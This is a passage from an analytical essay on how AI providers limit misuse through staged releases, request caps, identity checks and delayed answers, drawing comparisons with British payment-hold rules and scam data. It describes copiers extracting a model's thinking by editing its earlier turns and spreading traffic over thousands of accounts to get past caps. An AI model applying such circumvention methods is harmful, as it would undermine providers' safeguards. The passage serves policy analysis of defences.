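OpenAI also released its specialised biology model in stages. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), qualified American businesses could apply from April 2026, and eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September. A pharmaceutical company in Denmark therefore had to wait almost five months longer to apply than a similar one in Boston. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for university laboratories, but only in the United States.

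A staged release gives a provider time to find ordinary faults, and if something goes wrong, the provider only has to cut off a small group. It is less useful for discovering new kinds of misuse, because the provider chooses first users it considers trustworthy. For example, if drug companies behaved well for a year, the provider would learn little about what a fraudster or a poisoner would try.

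Anthropic staged the release of Fable 5 by subject, making the model's abilities in other fields available while the company worked on biology. This turned away fewer people than limiting the release to selected customers would have, and it let Anthropic monitor ordinary users from the first day.

Capping the number of requests a new account can make instead lowers the harm rate r in the loss formula, so misuse does less harm even if the provider takes just as long to recognise it. The cap matters most for misuse that needs volume. Alibaba's copying of Claude averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day from May to July. Spread over 5,000 accounts, that is about 330 a day each. If new accounts could make only 100 requests a day, the copiers would need more than 16,000 of them. That would be inconvenient but feasible, since one reseller already ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

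A cap would hardly affect the rental scammers, who need a few dozen messages a day, but it would hinder a start-up that begins serving customers in its first week. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it instead removed one feature from new developer accounts. Those accounts can no longer edit the model's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking, which copiers had done to extract that thinking. Existing accounts keep the feature until a later model comes out. This avoids disrupting established customers, but it also makes an old account more valuable to a copier.

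Identity checks make bans more effective because banned users have to find somebody else's documents to return. If the rental scammers needed 30 days to return instead of three, but still operated for nine days before each ban, they would be active 23% of the time instead of 75%.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical government document with a photograph and sometimes a live picture of the user's face. The company doesn't accept expired documents, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. Someone who has lost a passport and has only a paper replacement would therefore fail the check. A scammer might still pass by paying another person to show a genuine passport. The check can also put off people with good reasons for privacy, such as a journalist in a country where it is dangerous to ask about the government.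 An outside company holds the documents and pictures, and although contracts limit how it may use them, the collection would be a valuable target for thieves.

A narrow restriction can require more information about users than a broad one. If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. For foreign users, though, such checks would only have made the ban more certain.

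### Payment holds and delayed answers

A provider could also hold a suspicious answer for a few hours while somebody reads the rest of the account's history. British banks do something similar with payments. They normally have to deliver or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold some for up to a further 72 hours.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions:

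- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer, and it must establish them by the end of the next business day.
- It must need the extra time to contact the customer or somebody else who can help.
- It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what would help resolve it, unless the law forbids this.
- It must pay any interest or charges that the delay causes, whether or not it eventually sends the money.

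A bank therefore can't use the power to hold a whole category of payments, such as all first payments to a new landlord. The bank also has to pay for delays, which discourages careless holds. But it doesn't have to compensate customers for missed opportunities, so an honest tenant who loses a flat because the deposit arrived late gets no compensation for losing it.

Scams are so rare that most holds would affect honest customers. The *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments* reports that one in 10,188 payments over Britain's fast payment system in 2021 led to a scam of this kind. If banks held 1% of payments and caught every scam among them, they would still hold about 101 honest payments for each fraudulent one. The average scam cost its victim about £2,000 in 2023. If holding a scam payment saved half of that, the holds would be worthwhile as long as the delay cost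 each honest customer less than about £10. Many people would hardly notice a delayed birthday present, but a late deposit on a house could cost far more. The same paper forecast that banks would affect fewer than 1% of payments, which would improve the ratio if they chose those payments well.

HM Treasury forecast that the new power to delay payments would bring a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. Nobody seems to have isolated its actual effect. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams were about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims in the same month that the delay power took effect. The evaluation covered the reimbursement requirement and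 the publication of banks' fraud figures, and excluded the delay law.

The evaluation describes one payment company that introduced holds for riskier payments alongside new detection models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. The holds may have contributed, but the company changed too much at once for anyone to know how much. Across the market, banks recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for reimbursement, so stopping a payment before it leaves is much more effective than trying to recover the money afterwards.

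Stronger controls cost the payment companies an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including the cost of handling claims. They also made some payments, mainly risky ones, slower or more awkward, but people did not use the fast payment system less. This suggests that carefully targeted delays can be tolerable, although this evidence leaves out the tenants who lost flats.

Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Annual losses to scams involving international payments, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. That increase was more than half as large as the fall in domestic losses. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose by about £94 million, though they were already growing before the rule, and the domestic figures include many of them. People who misuse AI could likewise move to a provider that answers immediately.

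Delayed answers would probably also work less well than payment holds because an AI provider would be questioning the suspect. When a bank phones about a suspicious payment, it is usually talking to the victim, who wants to keep the money and may realise what is happening once somebody explains it. The rental scammers could reply that they manage flats in nine cities, and the reviewer would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

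A delay would also do little against someone planning a biological attack over several months, unless the reviewer recognised the plan. It would be more useful against misuse that needs many answers in quick succession. The thief who took login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours could have received only five answers in that time if each had taken six hours. But the provider would first have needed a reason to delay that account's answers.
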